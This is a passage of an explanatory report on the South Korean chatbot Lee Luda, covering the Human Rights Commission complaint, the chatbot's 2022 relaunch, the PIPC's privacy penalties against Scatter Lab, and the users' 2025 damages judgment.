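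Most of their demands went well beyond Scatter Lab. Lee's *Preventing the Abuse of Artificial Intelligence Technology* lists impact assessments and audits for AI, an equality act covering discrimination by AI systems, a right to refuse profiling and automated decisions, and tighter rules on consent and pseudonymised data.

The commission dismissed the complaint on 30 July. It said it could not investigate hate speech by Lee Luda because the chatbot was not a person, according to Lee's *Human Rights Commission "Cannot Investigate Hate Speech as It Is Not a Person"*. It also declined to examine whether the PIPC, the National Assembly, several other state bodies and the commission itself had failed in a duty to protect people. The groups accused it of evading the issue. They had a point about the first ground, because a company had built the chatbot and released it to hundreds of thousands of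 people, and one can investigate a company's conduct without treating its product as a person. The commission's stated reason leaves open whether it had the legal power to do so.

The commission did say that it might take up the subject as a policy matter. In May 2022 it issued guidelines on AI and human rights and recommended them to the prime minister and the relevant ministries. According to Cho's *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines... Recommends Government Compliance*, the guidelines prohibit discrimination and provide for human rights impact assessments, one of the groups' requests. Cho's report does not mention Lee Luda, so it is unclear whether the petition influenced the guidelines.

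### The return in October 2022

Scatter Lab officially launched Lee Luda 2.0 on 27 October 2022, a year and nine months after the suspension, on its own platform instead of Facebook Messenger. The main change was that the chatbot now generated sentences instead of using stored ones. Kim had told 채 in August 2021 that the aim was for the chatbot to take only the structure of a sentence from the data and change the content, so that "I'm still doing this" might become "I'm working hard". He also said that three people would check whether each piece of data was discriminatory, because one person's judgement was too subjective.

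The abuse-detection model and the penalties for abusive users followed an ethics checklist that Scatter Lab had announced in August 2022 with the science ministry and two public bodies. Lee reported that the company planned to make the penalties stricter after the launch. Lee gave no figures for how often the model caught abuse or how many users the company penalised.

Scatter Lab reported that 99.56% of replies in a random sample were safe, against a target of 99%. About one reply in 227 was therefore unsafe, and at that rate a person who received 300 replies in a day would get one or two unsafe ones on average. A random sample also consists mostly of ordinary conversation, whereas the trouble in 2021 came largely from people testing the chatbot or trying to steer it. Lee gives neither the size of the sample nor a comparable figure for the first version, so the improvement is impossible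 to measure.

The company also reported that, in a three-week trial that month, users of the new version had about 40% more conversation per week than users of the previous model, and that screenshots per person rose by about 85%.

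## The privacy penalties and the users' lawsuit

Eighteen months before Lee Luda returned, the PIPC penalised Scatter Lab for the way it had built the first version. The case began with the Science of Love users who protested in January 2021 about how the company had used their chats.

Some of the anger was about leaks. According to Kang, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*, phone numbers and addresses had appeared in conversations with Lee Luda, which is hard to reconcile with Kim's later statement that the company had removed every digit from the response database. But the main complaint was that users had provided their messages for one purpose and the company had used them for another, which would have been true without any leak.

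On 13 January, four civic groups made this complaint on legal grounds, objecting to a line in Science of Love that told users they agreed to the privacy policy by logging in. According to Choi's *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*, the groups argued that this broke the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), which requires separate consent for each item. They asked the PIPC for a thorough investigation and strict punishment.

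The PIPC had opened its formal investigation the day before. The Future of Privacy Forum attributes the investigation to media reports of Lee Luda's vulgar and discriminatory language. The complaints about data are a more likely reason, because they had been in the news for two days and the PIPC's job is to protect personal data. During the investigation, the PIPC consulted companies, lawyers, academics and civic groups about both the technology and the law.

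### Eight violations and two payments

The PIPC announced its decision on 28 April 2021. It found eight violations of PIPA, ordered Scatter Lab to correct its practices and imposed a total penalty of 103.3 million won (about $92,900). Jo's list of the violations, sorted by service, comes to eight if the violation involving children's data is counted once for the two older apps and once for Lee Luda.

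| Where | Violation |
|---|---|
| Text At and Science of Love | Failing to inform users clearly and obtain their clear consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Handling information about people's sexual lives without separate consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Keeping the data of people who had closed their accounts |
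| Text At and Science of Love | Neither destroying nor separately storing the data of people inactive for over a year |
| Lee Luda | Collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Lee Luda | Using KakaoTalk messages beyond the purpose for which the company had collected them |
| GitHub | Publishing pseudonymised data that included identifying details |

The total was a penalty surcharge of 55.5 million won plus administrative fines of 47.8 million won. Korean law ties a surcharge to the revenue connected with a violation, while an administrative fine has a fixed maximum. Jo and Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) gives only these two amounts, not what the company paid for each violation.

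All eight concern personal data. The PIPC punished neither the sexual conversations nor the hateful remarks. Even the finding about sexual life concerns what people had written about themselves in private chats, and Scatter Lab would have committed the same violation if Lee Luda had never sent a lewd reply.

### Consent by logging in

Scatter Lab claimed that users had consented to its use of their data for Lee Luda. The privacy policies of Text At and Science of Love listed "new service development" among the uses of personal data, and the company treated logging in as agreement to those policies. It argued that Lee Luda was a new service and so was covered.

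The PIPC disagreed, and it objected to more than how the company had collected consent. According to *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021), a note on the decision in a Korean law journal, the PIPC thought it hard to believe that users had agreed to a new service that could reveal their conversations to other people. It reasoned that even a user who had read the policy closely could not have foreseen Lee Luda from the phrase "new service development", and that using the conversations this way restricted users' control over their own information and exposed them to harm they could not predict.

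This argument is persuasive when applied to the response database. Someone who read the phrase in an app that analysed relationships might have expected a better affection score or a new personality test, but would hardly have expected the app's owner to send their messages to strangers.

This is less obvious for the training data. Scatter Lab trained its models on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting the personal details in them. Only about one sentence in 94 went into the response database. The rest were never sent to anyone as stored replies, so the PIPC's point about revealing conversations applies to them only weakly. The PIPC still found that the company had gone beyond the original purpose in training the chatbot as well as in running it. Training a chatbot on the chats would therefore apparently have been illegal even if it never repeated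 them, at least with consent this vague.

Accounts of the decision barely mention the people who chatted with Science of Love users on KakaoTalk but did not use the app themselves. Scatter Lab could obtain both sides of a conversation from one participant, and the other might never have heard of the app. A clearer privacy policy would not have helped these non-users, who never logged in and so could not consent by doing so. None of the violations that Jo lists deals separately with them, and the figure of 600,000 covers only the apps' users, so the number of people whose words Scatter Lab used was probably much higher.

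### Children, sexual life and old accounts

Scatter Lab set no minimum age for its services and did not check users' ages. According to PIPC figures reported by Yonhap, it collected data from 48,000 children under 14 through Text At, 120,000 through Science of Love and 39,000 through Lee Luda. The total is 207,000, though children who used more than one service may be counted more than once. The 39,000 who talked to Lee Luda were about 5% of the 820,000 users that Kim later claimed for it. The forum posts had shown that the chatbot could give sexual replies, but the violation was only that the company had collected the children's data without asking a parent or guardian.

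PIPA requires consent for information about sexual life that is separate from the consent for ordinary personal data. An app that invited people to upload conversations with their partners was bound to collect a good deal of this information, so Scatter Lab could not have relied on a general agreement to its privacy policy, even a well-drafted one.

The two findings about old accounts concern people who had stopped using the apps. The company failed to destroy the data, including chats, of users who had closed their accounts. It was also required to destroy or separately store the data of users inactive for more than a year, and did not. It is unclear whether Lee Luda used any of these people's messages.

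### The sentences on GitHub

The last violation began before Lee Luda was released. From October 2019 to January 2021, anyone could download 1,431 sentences from KakaoTalk that Scatter Lab had posted with an AI model on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The sentences contained 22 given names without surnames and 34 place names, and showed people's gender and whether the two speakers were friends or lovers.

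Accounts differ on how precise the places were. The Future of Privacy Forum describes them as "excluding districts and neighborhoods", which would leave little more than the names of cities. Jo says they were at the level of districts and neighbourhoods, and Park gives the Korean units, *gu* (a district of a large city) and *dong* (a neighbourhood within it). Park and Jo are almost certainly right. The finer units make better sense of the ruling, since a city's name would do little to identify anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum's wording also closely follows its description of the names as "excluding last names", so the error is most likely a mistranslation.

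The ruling was based on a rule about pseudonymised data, which is personal data altered so that nobody can identify the person without additional information. Under Article 28-2(2) of PIPA, a company that gives such data to others must not include anything that could be used to identify a particular individual. A common given name doesn't identify anyone by itself, but combined with a neighbourhood, a gender and the fact that the speaker was talking to a boyfriend, it might let someone who already knew the couple identify the person. The 1,431 sentences contained only 56 names and places, so such combinations were probably rare.

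This was the smallest disclosure and the easiest to avoid. One person could have read all 1,431 sentences in about two hours, at five seconds each.

### Too strict or too small

The decision took about 100 days and several meetings. "Even the experts did not agree," said the PIPC's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, who described the debate as more intense than ever before. His published remarks do not explain what divided the experts. He said he wanted companies to learn from the case that they may not use data from one service in another without telling people clearly and getting their consent.

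Park argues that the ruling was hard on AI companies. A business that collects chats often does not know what it will build from them years later, when it is difficult to ask everyone for new consent. So it asks for broad permission at the start, but after the Lee Luda decision that permission may be invalid.

Amendments to South Korea's data laws had given companies another route by letting them use pseudonymised data to develop new services. Park doubts that this works for conversations. A company can delete the column of names from a customer table, but in a chat a name can appear anywhere, perhaps shortened or misspelled. Park thinks it is practically very hard to find and remove every piece of personal information. He suggests interpreting the law so that it punishes a company for missing some of it only if there was intent or gross negligence. Even then, a company would struggle to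 know how thorough it had to be.

Park also doesn't expect much from South Korea's "regulatory sandbox", which suspends certain rules for a new product for a limited time. The government had used it to let a service for official electronic notices convert people's resident registration numbers without asking each person. But he thinks a scheme for lifting public regulations fits poorly with people's rights over their own information, and wants legislation that defines the fair use of data.

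Park is a partner in the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, whose newsletter of 13 May, *개인정보보호위원회의 '이루다' 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021), describes growing tension in the industry after the decision. The difficulty he raises is real for any company that trains a model on conversations, but it is a weak defence of Scatter Lab. The PIPC found that the company had taken no steps at all to protect personal information in the training data, not that it had missed a few misspelled names among billions of sentences. The data included phone numbers, most of which a simple program can find by their pattern. If Kim was right that the company had removed all digits from the response database, it knew how to remove phone numbers.

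Asking users for consent again would also have been easier than it may seem, because Scatter Lab still ran the apps and could have shown active users a new request the next time they opened them. Many would presumably have refused, and their likely objection is a reason to ask them.

The argument that the penalty was too small rests mostly on the amount per user. Dividing 103.3 million won by 600,000 users gives about 172 won each, or 15 US cents. Even that overstates the penalty per user, because the total also covers violations involving the GitHub posting and the children who used Lee Luda. A company that expected a penalty of this size might reasonably have decided that the data was worth more.

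Scatter Lab's surcharge was also tiny compared with those the PIPC imposed on Facebook and Netflix four months later, in August 2021. Those came to 6.66 billion won, according to the legal directory Legal 500, or 120 times as much as Scatter Lab's. But the administrative fines in that case were only 29 million won, less than Scatter Lab's, so the difference in surcharges probably has more to do with the companies' revenues than with how seriously the PIPC took each case.

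Besides the payment, the company had lost its most popular product and had promised in January to destroy the response database and the dialogue model, which must have cost far more than 103.3 million won to build. Those losses were a serious deterrent for a startup, but most of them came from the public reaction rather than the PIPC, so a company whose users never found out would have faced none of them.

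Scatter Lab publicly accepted the decision. It said it felt "a heavy sense of social responsibility", would carry out the PIPC's corrective measures and was working to restrict its services for children under 14. The PIPC promised AI companies a checklist for protecting personal data and advice at their offices.

### The users go to court

The 103.3 million won did not include any compensation for users, who had to sue for it. They had started to organise within days of the suspension. Kang reports that by the evening of 21 January 2021, 286 people had applied to join a collective lawsuit through a website for joint legal actions whose name means "angry people". Their law firm, Taerim, then closed the first round of applications and said it would consider a second.

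Although the users objected to Scatter Lab having their messages, they first asked a court to make sure the company kept them. They might be unable to prove any damage once the company destroyed the response database and the model, as it had promised. They wanted the court to preserve both the original collection of chats and the 100 million sentences chosen for Lee Luda. They planned to secure this evidence and then claim damages based on the government's findings.

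They had good reason to worry about proof. The Asia Business Daily's *Court Recognizes 'Yogiotte' Liability for Damages Over Customer Data Leak* describes a South Korean case over a hacked accommodation-booking service in which 12 plaintiffs got nothing because they could not show that the leak had affected them. A Science of Love user faced a harder task, because Lee Luda's sentences appeared without the writers' names and a short message about being tired could have been anyone's.

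The judgment took more than four years. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the users and ordered Scatter Lab to compensate them (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer ordered to compensate victims in privacy-breach class action*). According to Hogan Lovells' summary, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab (Seoul Eastern District Court's Civil Division)*, the court found, as the PIPC had, that the company had used about 9.4 billion lines of conversation from around 600,000 people without clear and meaningful consent.

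Scatter Lab argued that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently, and that it did not need consent because training the chatbot was "scientific research". The court rejected both arguments.

The first argument was hard to sustain after what the PIPC had found in the training data. The second matters more to other companies. Developing a language model does involve research, and Scatter Lab's engineers had published technical work. But if building a commercial chatbot counted as scientific research, almost any AI company could have made the same argument about almost any data, and the consent requirement would have meant little in the industry that most wanted people's conversations. Park reads the amended law as allowing companies to use pseudonymised data to develop new services, which leaves more room for commercial work. Even that reading would not have helped Scatter Lab, because it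 had failed to pseudonymise the data properly.

The awards ranged from 100,000 won ($73) to 400,000 won per person, according to Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. They were about 580 to 2,300 times the 172 won per user that the company had paid in penalties. The court seems to have set each award according to how badly the company had treated that plaintiff's data. In the accommodation case, the awards ranged from 50,000 to 400,000 won, depending on the harm to each person. The maximum was the same in both cases, although hackers had stolen the hotel bookings and Scatter Lab had chosen to use the chats itself.

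The court awarded damages only to the plaintiffs, who had to sign up for the case, although English-language reports call it a class action. It is unclear how many of the 286 original applicants remained by 2025. If all of them had won, the company would have owed between 28.6 million and 114.4 million won, and the upper figure is more than the PIPC's total penalty. Paying the lowest award to all 600,000 users would have cost 60 billion won.

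Lee reported on 15 July 2025 that Scatter Lab had appealed. Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as effective but under appeal, so a higher court may still change the awards or take a different view of what counts as scientific research.
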